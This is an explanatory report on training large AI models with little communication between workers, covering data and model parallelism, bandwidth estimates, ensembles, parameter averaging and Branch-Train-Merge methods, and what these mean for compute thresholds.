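# Training large AI models with little or no communication between workers, and what it means for the control of computing power

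## Why large models are normally trained in one place

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training large AI models on groups of chips that exchange data rarely, once, or never. Normally, thousands of chips in one data centre work on the same model and pool their results every few seconds. Companies want low-communication methods because it is hard to find enough electric power for a single huge site. Smaller groups have no such site and want to combine the hardware they own. The methods also matter to governments because compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to training runs above a given amount of computation, work best when a large run needs a large, visible building.

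Whether it does need one depends mostly on how much data the chips have to pass to one another while they train.

### A training step

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using a very long calculation. Training adjusts some of the numbers in this calculation, which are called parameters. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model used as an example below, has 671 billion of them. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

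Training proceeds in steps, and *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compute the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. They then apply the optimiser, a rule that uses the gradient to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next batch starts from the new parameters. Recent models use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens, and a full run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

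Two features of this procedure cause most of the problems discussed later. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as the model. Each step also depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel.

The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a common approximation, used for instance in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is

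C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. (In models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, such as DeepSeek v3, N counts only those in use.) Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and saw about 15 trillion tokens, which makes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, estimate that 18,823 of Google's TPU v5p chips, running at half their peak speed, could do this in about 17 days. On the same assumptions a single chip would need some 870 years.

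Developers accept such bills because of scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a scaling law as a fitted formula of the kind L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), in which the loss L falls towards a floor L∞ as compute (or data, or model size) grows. The fall is slow because α is small. A model is compute-optimal if a fixed compute budget is divided between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) to give the lowest loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found from more than 400 training runs that this means raising both in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately go far past that ratio (Llama 3 70B had over 200 tokens per parameter) because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained.

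### Dividing the work

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism, which divides the work among workers. A worker is a chip or group of chips that computes on its own between exchanges. Each worker holds a full copy of the model's parameters, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch of text. The workers then average their gradients and all make the same update, so their replicas stay identical from one step to the next.

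Workers average their gradients through an operation called all-reduce. In the common version, the workers form a ring, and each divides its gradient into as many pieces as there are workers. Each worker passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum along, until each piece includes every worker's contribution. The finished sums then travel around the ring again so that every worker has them all. Each worker sends nearly twice the size of the gradient in total, whether there are ten workers or a thousand. The exchange therefore takes about 2 × the gradient's size ÷ the bandwidth, where bandwidth is the number of bits a connection carries per second.

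As more workers share a batch, each has less computing to do per step, but the exchange of gradients takes as long as before. Engineers can overlap much of the exchange with the computation by sending the gradients of the model's last layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. If the exchange takes longer than the computation, though, the chips still have to wait for the network. Austin and colleagues calculate that to avoid this wait over the fastest links inside a cluster, each TPU v5p chip needs at least 850 to 2,550 tokens of every batch, depending on how many links it can use at once.

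Memory also limits data parallelism. Each worker must store the parameters, the gradient and the optimiser's running records, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter according to the Playbook. At that rate, a model with 405 billion parameters needs 6,480 gigabytes, while an H100, NVIDIA's standard training chip of recent years, has 80. In *BASE Layers*, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) could fit at most about 1.5 billion parameters on one of their chips.

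Past that point the model itself has to be split, and this is model parallelism. It comes in two main forms, with very different appetites for bandwidth:

- Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer. The chips must combine partial results several times per layer, and much of this they cannot hide behind other work. In the Playbook's benchmarks, speed per chip dropped markedly when the group grew from 8 GPUs to 16, because 8 was the number in one server and anything beyond had to use a slower network.
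- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers, and each chip hands its intermediate results to the next. The traffic is light. On the other hand chips stand idle while a batch makes its way down the line, unless engineers schedule many small batches to fill the gaps.

Large training runs combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. According to Narayanan's slides on Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA used 8-way tensor parallelism and 12-way pipeline parallelism, so each replica of the model occupied 96 GPUs. Sixty-four replicas trained in parallel, for a total of 6,144 GPUs. Even with excellent networking, the GPUs reached only 41 per cent of their theoretical speed.

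Each worker in a run of this kind is a group of 96 chips with very dense wiring inside. Most low-communication methods leave that wiring unchanged and try to reduce the traffic between workers.

### The same exchange over a home connection

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how bad things get without a data-centre network. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, supposes that ordinary internet users train a model like DeepSeek v3 by plain data parallelism, each with a typical upload speed of 60 Mbps (million bits per second). DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens came in batches of up to 63 million, so:

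- 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates
- 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days per update
- 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The middle line has a factor of 2 because the gradients travel up the connection and back down. The calculation includes all 671 billion parameters, even those that a given token does not use.

A single network port in a modern AI data centre carries 400 Gbps, over 6,000 times as much, and would transfer the same update in about 107 seconds. With one port per worker, the exchanges for the whole run would still take about 290 days. But one of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, which holds 72 GPUs, has 72 of these ports, with a combined capacity of 28,800 Gbps. At that rate, an update takes 1.5 seconds and the exchanges for the whole run take about four days.

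The 5,000-year estimate is rough. It leaves out computing time and assumes that every participant has a machine that can hold the model, which takes nearly 11 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Sending the gradients at 16 bits, a common choice, would halve the estimate, but training would still take far too long to be practical.

Bigger batches do not solve the problem either, although they would mean fewer exchanges. Under Austin and colleagues' condition, with a 60 Mbps line, each TPU would need around 60 million tokens per step to keep busy, about as much as DeepSeek's whole cluster processed in one step. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the gradient is also already accurate, so adding more text to the batch helps little.

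### Communicating less

A designer can reduce two of the quantities in Epoch AI's calculation, the number of exchanges and the number of bits in each. The available methods can be ordered by how often the workers communicate. The times below are from the same calculation, applied to each case at 60 Mbps, and exclude time spent computing.

| Workers communicate | What they exchange | Time spent sending |
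|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing during training | None |
| Once, at the end | Their finished parameters | About 8 days |
| Every H steps (here H = 500) | The change in their parameters since the last exchange | Over 10 years |
| Every step, with less data (here 4 bits per entry) | A compressed gradient | Over 600 years |

Workers that never communicate produce separate models, which their owner can still use as an ensemble by averaging their outputs or taking a majority vote. If the workers communicate once, at the end, they can merge their models into one, most simply by averaging the parameters. Each model may also have been trained on a different part of the data and specialize in it. With an exchange every H steps, each worker takes H ordinary training steps alone (inner steps), and then all the workers jointly update a shared model (an outer step). DiLoCo, published in 2023, is the best-known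 method of this kind, and the table's figure of 500 is the highest H that Epoch AI reports for it. The methods in the last row still exchange gradients at every step, but they round the gradient's entries to a few bits or send only the largest entries.

The methods in the last two rows work well together. An exchange every 500 steps at 4 bits cuts the 5,000 years to a little over one, which looks like a problem engineering could solve. Reinforcement learning allows another arrangement, in which most machines only run the model and send back its answers.

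Reducing communication lowers the quality of the model. Ordinary data parallelism gives the same result as training on one enormous chip, apart from rounding. But a worker that takes 500 steps alone drifts away from the others, and averaging the results is not equivalent to training together. Compression also discards information. The loss in quality has to be measured by experiment, because it cannot be calculated from bandwidth figures.

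### One owner with many sites, or many owners

Two different kinds of project use these techniques. In multi-site training, one organisation trains a model across several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their hardware, usually over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debate conflates the two, and propose calling the first "distributed" training. They sort examples by the number of places and the number of parties involved. One party trained xAI's Grok 3 in one place, one party trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in several places, and many parties in many places trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect organised.

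Writers still use "decentralised" to mean different things. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a piece of policy journalism, discusses Microsoft's and Google's links between their own data centres as decentralised training. Epoch AI uses the word both for volunteers on home connections and for a single company with 23 sites.

The 23-site case, which comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, shows why the two need separate names. Epoch AI imagines a company that wants 10 gigawatts for one training run and cannot get it in one place. The company builds data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of its own fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek v3, and the sites run a full all-reduce at every step. Light covers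 the distance in only 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the home line, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, while computing each batch takes nearly 5 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost 410 million dollars, less than one per cent of the cost of constructing the data centres.

So an owner with enough money can spread a training run over a thousand kilometres or more without a low-communication method. This has partly happened. Google's report on its Gemini Ultra model, quoted by a commenter under *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT 5*, describes ordinary synchronous training across multiple data centres, with data parallelism between the clusters. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

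Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training with no central coordinating entity. Their own example, INTELLECT-1, is a doubtful fit because Prime Intellect organised it, and they grant that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised. Ownership of the hardware is a clearer criterion, and it also corresponds to what a government can do. A company with 23 sites has permits, power contracts and an address, and each of its sites is still a large industrial plant. A pool of strangers' machines has none of these, and its members may join or leave in the middle of a run.

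Google used fibre links to train across several data centres, so its success is not evidence that volunteers with home connections could soon do the same, though it is sometimes taken that way. Equally, the slowness of home connections does not mean that a company or state able to lay its own cable would be unable to train across several sites.

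## Training separate models and letting them vote

Each of M workers trains a complete model alone, so the workers need no network between them during training. The owner then uses the M models as an ensemble, putting each question to all of them. Models with the same design and training text still turn out different if each starts from its own random parameters or reads the text in its own order, so one is sometimes right where another is wrong.

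Each worker has to fit a whole model into its own memory and train it on its own chips. Eight workers therefore train eight small models, while a data centre with the same chips would train one large one. A fair test compares the ensemble with a single model trained with the same total compute.

### Combining the outputs

A majority vote works when answers are short and easy to compare, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the number at the end of a maths problem. The models need nothing in common, and each only has to send a few characters. (Some methods also take votes during training, on which way to shift each parameter, but those workers are all updating one model.)

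Counting votes doesn't work for open-ended text. Eight models asked for a program will write eight different programs, so each gets one vote even if all eight are good. One alternative is to combine the models token by token. At each step, every model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The owner averages these probabilities across the models, uses the average to pick a token, adds it to the text and gives the longer text to all the models for the next step.

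The two common methods are to average the models' probabilities and to average their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying the M models' probabilities together, taking the M-th root and rescaling, so a very low probability from one model can pull the result close to zero. If one model gives a token a probability of 60 per cent and another gives it 0.01 per cent, the plain average is 30 per cent, but in a two-token vocabulary the logit average is only about 1 per cent. In practice the choice matters little. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tests both methods on a pair of very small models with an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte of text. Averaging probabilities reduced the loss to 1.514, and averaging logits reduced it to 1.512.

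*Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested token-by-token averaging on tasks where voting is impossible. The method produces several separate chains of reasoning, then writes one answer by averaging the logits that follow from each chain. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, first-attempt success improved by 8.28 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model and 7.58 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. On maths and science questions with definite answers, the method did about as well as a majority vote or slightly better.

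All the chains came from the same model, though, so the experiment supports the averaging rule but doesn't test separate training. Sampling one model several times and voting on the results also requires training only that model, so an ensemble of separately trained models has to offer something more. It might, because repeated samples share whatever the single model has learned wrongly, but Wang and colleagues do not test this.

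Token-by-token averaging also has practical drawbacks. The members need the same vocabulary, or some way of translating between vocabularies, and they have to exchange data for every token they generate. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 16 bits per entry, each member sends about 2 million bits per token, which takes about a thirtieth of a second on the 60 Mbps home line from the earlier example. This would add over half a minute to a thousand-token answer. So members on home connections can train without a network but may need one to generate text together.

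### How much a vote can gain

Suppose three models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.7³ = 0.343
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441
- majority right: 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the vote raises accuracy from 70 to 78.4 per cent. Five such models would reach 83.7 per cent and eleven would reach 92.2.

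Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent models each answer 40 per cent of two-choice questions correctly, their majority vote is correct only 35.2 per cent of the time. (When there are many possible wrong answers, the wrong votes are split among them, and the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.) An ensemble is therefore a poor way to gain abilities that most of its members lack.

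This arithmetic assumes that the models make errors independently, but models that learned from similar text tend to fail on the same questions. If the three models always succeeded and failed together, voting would leave them at 70 per cent. If that happened on half the questions and they were independent on the other half, voting would bring them to 74.2 per cent.

For averages there is an exact formula. Let each member's error have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. Then

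variance of the average = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of a single member's variance.

| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 8 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging a thousand members is hardly better than averaging two. Averaging also reduces only the variance, which is one part of the error. It does not reduce a bias that every member shares because they are all too small or all learned from the same flawed text.

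Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the equivalent for language models. They define the spread of an ensemble as the average loss of its members minus the loss of the ensemble, so it equals the reduction in loss from averaging. The spread is zero if all members make the same predictions. It depends on M roughly as the formula implies, so two members give about half the gain of an unlimited number, and eight give about seven-eighths.

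Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed the spread for 72 combinations of publicly available models, and for small models of their own that predict text one character at a time. As models grow, their predictions converge and the spread shrinks. But the error that the members share shrinks faster, so averaging removes a growing fraction of the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor L∞. Extrapolating their curves to members with a trillion parameters each, they estimate that an unlimited ensemble would remove between 13 and 33 per cent of a member's reducible loss, depending on the family of models. This extrapolation goes far beyond the model sizes they measured and depends on an estimate of the floor, which nobody knows exactly.

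### Keeping the members different

Small changes to the training setup are enough to make models differ. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles whose members had different starting parameters, different orders of the training text, or both. Either change alone gave most of the benefit.

Shared training does far more harm. Volunteers would naturally start from one partly trained model, because that saves everyone the early part of the work. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imitated this with their character-level models by splitting a run into branches at different points. Their fitted curve implies that two models that separate halfway through training lose about 63 per cent of the spread that two independent models would have, and that two that separate with a tenth of the run left lose about 82 per cent. Models that trained only small add-on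 matrices (LoRA adapters) on top of a frozen model were two to four times less diverse than full branches from the same point.

They also tried to make the branches differ more by rewarding disagreement during training. The spread more than doubled, but the individual models got worse by almost the same amount, and the ensembles barely improved.

Mixing models from different developers is another way to get variety, but if the models are unequal, an ensemble can beat its average member and still lose to its best one. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five small open models pooled their work by taking turns improving a program, rather than by voting. The final program was 25.4 per cent better than what the average small model achieved alone. It was also 5.8 per cent better than what the best small model achieved, but that difference was not statistically significant. The practical advantage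 was that nobody had to know beforehand which model was best.

### Against one larger model at equal compute

Suppose that reducible loss falls with training compute as C^(−0.154). If an owner splits a compute budget equally among eight members, each member's reducible loss is 8^0.154 ≈ 1.38 times that of a single model trained on the whole budget. To match the single model, averaging has to remove about 27 per cent of each member's reducible loss.

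An ensemble of eight models gets seven-eighths of the possible gain, so an unlimited ensemble of the same models would have to remove about 31 per cent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolate six model families to a trillion parameters. Only one reaches 31 per cent, at 33 per cent, and its pairs combine models from two different generations. The other five are between 13 and 20 per cent.

The answer depends on the exponent. For DataDecide, a family of open research models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit an exponent of about 0.128 instead of 0.154. Each of eight members would then have about 31 per cent more reducible loss than the single model. For the eight together to match the single model, an unlimited ensemble would have to remove about 27 per cent of a member's reducible loss. Their projected reductions for DataDecide are 17 and 19 per cent, so the ensemble would still do worse than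 the single model.

The same assumptions also limit how much extra members can help. If an ensemble with unlimited members removes 20 per cent of the reducible loss, it matches a single model trained with about 4.3 times the compute of one member. This is discouraging for someone with many small, disconnected machines, at least while there is plenty of training text.

Direct measurements fit the picture. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two and three models with single models of equal cost, and most of the ensembles lost, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. One comparison shows how much depends on what "equal" means. They took two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each, both trained on about 29.5 billion tokens:

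- A single model with 759 million parameters, trained on the same text, did slightly worse than the pair (0.5650 against 0.5594 nats per byte).
- A smaller single model, with 598 million parameters but 36.7 billion tokens of text, used nearly the same compute as the pair and tied with it, also at 0.5594.

The larger single model was trained on too little text for its size. The compute-optimal rule is to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so a fair comparison for a pair is a single model about 1.4 times the size of each member, trained on 1.4 times as much text. Even this tie is only suggestive, because the researchers used models that were already available and at different stages of their training schedules.

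Since spread shrinks more slowly than total loss, an ensemble should eventually beat a single model if the fitted curves hold. For DataDecide, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that two models start to beat one trained with the same total compute somewhere between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. Adding a third member would become worthwhile only somewhere between 1.3 trillion and 620 trillion. The ranges are wide because a small change in the assumed floor shifts the estimates a lot, and even these ranges leave out other sources of error.

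On specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, the members disagreed more, and many ensembles beat single models that used the same amount of compute. An ensemble may therefore be more useful near the limits of what its members learned than on ordinary web text.

Some older comparisons favoured ensembles much more. In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that groups of smaller image classifiers could be more accurate than one large classifier while using fewer operations to run. The advantage grew as the models became larger. They suggested that ensembles do especially well when models approach the limit of what their dataset can support. In *On Anytime Learning at Macroscale* (2021), ensembles of language models also did best for a given amount of computation, but the text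 arrived in large instalments over time, and the models had to learn from each in turn. Neither study covers the usual case, in which a language model has a fixed budget and more fresh text than it can use.

### When text is scarcer than chips

Kim and colleagues asked how best to train when the amount of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They chose this question because the compute developers use for training grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3 per cent. To imitate a future in which text is scarce relative to compute, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text many times.

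With the normal recipe, too many repetitions or too many parameters soon made the models memorise the text, and their loss on new text went up. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, fixed this for single models, and larger ones were then always better. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to the results to estimate the limit of each recipe. In the table, a loss 0.1 lower means the model gives about 10 per cent more probability to the token that actually comes next.

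| Recipe, with 200 million tokens of text | Loss |
|---|---|
| Single model, ordinary weight decay | 3.75 |
| Single model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 (extrapolated) |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 (extrapolated) |

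An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already did better than the estimated limit for a single model. Compared with the models that did best alone, the best members of a large ensemble made twice as many passes over the text and used half the weight decay. Each one therefore memorised more, but averaging cancelled part of the damage. The gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit fell roughly as 1/M, where M is the number of models, as the formula for averages predicts.

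The members still can't be too small. Even with an unlimited number of members, an ensemble of 150-million-parameter models came out worse than the limit for a single model, because averaging can't correct an error that all the members share.

The advantage also held on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Five 300-million-parameter models together averaged 63.0 per cent on three sets of questions, while a single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay scored 60.7. The five models have about as many parameters in total as the single one.

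Kim and colleagues recommend training two 300-million-parameter models in place of one with 600 million, but the pair uses about twice the training compute. In their tuned settings, the small models each make 16 passes over the text and the larger one makes 8. This is reasonable in their setting, because more than 8 passes would not have helped the larger model. The result therefore shows a way to use compute that would otherwise be wasted, and it does not contradict the losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found with equal compute.

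*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) gives independent support, using 100 million tokens of text. Ensembles of four models had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than wider or deeper single models with the same product of parameters and training tokens. The best number of passes over the text fell from 21 for the smallest single models to 6 for the largest, so larger models ran out of useful training sooner.

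Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage persisted. Even 1.6 billion tokens is less than 1/9,000 of the text used to train Llama 3 70B. Most of their models were also trained on far fewer than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter.

A more practical case is teaching an existing model a new subject. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained with their improved recipe averaged 35.8 per cent on three maths tests. Combining two such models raised the average to 38.8 per cent, four to 40.4 and eight to 40.6. A single model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection reached 39.2 per cent. Combining models helped even though they all started from the same one, but going from four to eight added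 almost nothing.

Disconnected workers can do well when text is scarce, because each can receive the whole collection in a single transfer and it doesn't matter that they all train on the same text. If trillions of fresh tokens were available, each worker training alone would process only a small part of what the group could process together.

### The cost of use, and distillation

The owner of an ensemble pays for training once and for every answer M times over. Eight models with 300 million parameters each take about as much arithmetic per token as one model with 2.4 billion. At equal training compute the comparison is unfavourable too. If every model is compute-optimal, each of eight members is about 2.8 times smaller than the single model they replace, so together they are 2.8 times larger, and an answer costs 2.8 times as much. For a model with millions of users that could easily outweigh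 any saving in training. (Whether a law counts the training compute of each member or of the whole ensemble is a separate question.)

Distillation avoids this by training one new model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble write a large amount of text without any prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a student on the mixture from scratch. The ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32, and the best single model of the members' size had 3.57. The 300-million-parameter student reached 3.36. By their calculation, it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the single model and needed an eighth of the computing power to run.

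More than half of this improvement was possible without an ensemble. When Kim and colleagues used one 300-million-parameter model to teach a student of the same size, the student reached about 3.43, although it and the ensemble's student did not train for equally long. The original text was essential in these experiments. A student that learned only from a single teacher's writing performed much worse than the teacher.

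Distillation is convenient for workers who are far apart because the members never have to run together. The student learned better from text that the members had written individually than from text they had written jointly by averaging logits. Each worker can therefore generate text from its own model and send it as a file, without sending parameters or gradients. Kim and colleagues used about 10 billion tokens of generated text, which at 4 bytes per token is 40 gigabytes and takes an hour and a half to send over a 60 Mbps line.

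But somebody still has to train the student. In this experiment it processed 33.4 billion tokens, counting repetitions, while each member processed about 6.7 billion if it made the 32 passes that the ensemble recipe calls for. Training the student therefore took about five times as much compute as training any one member, and more than half as much as training the whole ensemble. This is the largest single training job, and it has to run in one place unless the group uses a method that lets workers communicate during training.

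## Combining separately trained models into one

Distillation turns an ensemble into one model, but it takes another large training job. Combining the parameters of the finished models directly takes much less computation. The quality of the result depends mostly on how much training the models shared before being trained separately.

### Averaging parameters

Averaging the parameters of two networks that started from different random parameters usually produces a network that performs poorly. A network with one input and two units is enough to show why. Each unit multiplies the input by its first weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies that by its second weight. The network then adds the two units' results.

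| | Weights of unit 1 | Weights of unit 2 | Output for input 3 | Output for input −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Network B | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Their average | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network B is network A with its units swapped, so the two behave identically, but averaging their weights produces a network that returns zero for every input. A real layer has thousands of units, and the random initialization largely determines which unit performs which function. Averaging the models' outputs, as in an ensemble, avoids this problem because the order of the units inside each model doesn't affect its output.

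One-shot averaging, in which machines train without communicating and then average their parameters once at the end, is older than large neural networks. In *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2010), Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues gave each machine its own share of the data and proved that the method works for convex problems. For these problems, the loss of the averaged model is never higher than the average loss of the separate models. A neural network's loss is not convex. It has many minima, and the midpoint between two of them may have a much higher loss than either.

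Two networks are linearly mode connected if there is no such ridge between them. Formally, if their parameters are θ_A and θ_B, the loss stays about as low at every point

(1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, for t between 0 and 1

and the plain average is the point t = 1/2. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers for a while, copied them, and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. With the larger networks, copies made at the very start ended up with a ridge between them. Copies made somewhat later, but still within about the first fifth of training, did not.

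Shared early training therefore makes averaging possible but hurts ensembles, because it makes their members too similar.

Two projects from 2022 fine-tuned copies of a fully trained model separately and then averaged them. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model many times with different settings and averaged the best versions. One average reached 90.94 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which was a record at the time. This method used models that would otherwise be discarded after a search for good settings, but it did not divide up a training run, because every version trained on the same images. Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues did divide the work in *lo-fi*. They had each server fine-tune its own copy without communicating with the others, then averaged the copies. The result matched ordinary fine-tuning, in which servers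 communicate at every step, for both image classifiers and language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. The best early evidence on merging models after longer training comes from *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022). Li and colleagues trained eight models from the same random starting parameters, each on a different kind of text. When they averaged the models, the perplexity was in the thousands. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. For averaging to work, the models needed a period of shared training as well as identical starting parameters.

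### Branch-Train-Merge

Branch-Train-Merge builds that common period into the method and gives each worker a different subject. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Seed: all the GPUs together train one model on mixed text, synchronising at every step as usual.
2. Branch: each worker receives a copy of this seed model.
3. Train: each worker continues training its copy on one domain, meaning text from one kind of source, such as court opinions or Reddit. The copy becomes a specialist model.
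4. Merge: the owner adds the finished specialists to a collection.

The last step has a misleading name, because the collection still consists of separate models. The owner can mix their outputs, giving more weight to specialists that have better predicted the text so far. Suppose legal text and program code were equally likely beforehand, and the legal specialist gave the text so far four times the probability that the code specialist did. By Bayes' rule, the legal specialist then gets 80 per cent of the weight. The owner can instead use similar weights to average the specialists' parameters into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than the seed.

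Li and colleagues compared these options with a single model trained on all eight domains. Each approach used the same total number of training updates, and the separately trained models used half of theirs to train the seed. The table gives the perplexity on the training domains when each model has 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model used | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Single model trained on everything | 14.2 |
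| Plain average of the specialists | 18.0 |
| Most suitable specialist alone | 13.8 |
| Weighted average of the specialists | 13.4 |
| Mixed outputs of the specialists | 13.0 |

The weighted average beats the single model, but it requires a different merged model for each domain, with averaging weights estimated from a small sample of that domain's text. The plain average, which gives one model for all domains, is worse than the single model. Mixing outputs works best but needs all eight specialists, which have 10.4 billion parameters in total. Its advantage also held on eight domains that none of the models had trained on, with a perplexity of 16.3 against 18.4.

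Specialisation explains why these results differ from those in the previous section, where splitting a compute budget among several models usually gave worse results than training one larger model. When Li and colleagues divided the same text among the models at random, the ensemble had an average perplexity of 18.9 over all 16 domains, against 16.3 for the single model and 14.6 for the specialists.

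Separate training was also faster. Training the single model meant keeping 128 GPUs synchronised, while each specialist used 16 and completed updates 33 per cent faster. In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained 64 specialists in four batches, starting each new specialist from a weighted average of the existing ones. The collection took 2,565 GPU-hours and performed about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model that took 6,144. They left the budgets unequal to show the saving. But someone had to gather the existing models before each new batch, so the workers were not completely isolated.

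### Finding the domains automatically

Most web text isn't labelled by subject. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a version called c-BTM, which sorts documents into clusters of equal size by the words they contain. Each worker trains a specialist model on one cluster. For a new text, the system compares its words with the centre of each cluster and mixes the outputs of the nearest specialists.

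The specialists started from OPT, a family of open models that Meta had already trained. With 168 billion tokens of further training, 16 clusters worked best. More clusters left each specialist with too little text (about 1.3 billion tokens at 128 clusters), though the collection still beat a single model the size of one specialist. The best number of clusters increased with the training budget.

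Gururangan and colleagues also compared the 16 specialists, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with a single model of 6.7 billion. They used only the four most relevant specialists for each token. The specialists reached the same perplexity with 3.5 times less training compute, including the compute used to train the seeds. On six text-classification tasks the two were practically equal, at 68.8 and 69.0 per cent.

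The savings may not carry over to larger models. When the specialists had 6.7 billion parameters, they still beat a single model of that size, but by less. Gururangan and colleagues think this is because the larger seed model had already received far more training, which would leave less for the specialists to add.

### Joining specialists into one network

A collection of whole models is awkward to fine-tune, for instance to make it follow instructions. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) instead combines the models into a single mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token, so a token uses only a fraction of the parameters.

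To combine separately trained specialists into a mixture-of-experts model, developers put the specialists' feed-forward blocks side by side as experts in each layer. They average the other parameters, mainly those of the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. The router is still untrained and the averaged layers fit the blocks imperfectly, so the whole network then needs a period of joint training on all the data.

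The seed model was Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The maths specialist trained on another 201 billion, the code specialist on 210 billion and the Wikipedia specialist on 42 billion. The combined model, which included the seed as a fourth member, then trained on 80 billion more. The table shows average scores on tests of maths, code, knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Average score |
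|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, the seed | 40.7 |
| Specialists with mixed outputs | 43.4 |
| One ordinary model, same data | 44.5 |
| Mixture-of-experts trained jointly throughout, similar compute | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 |

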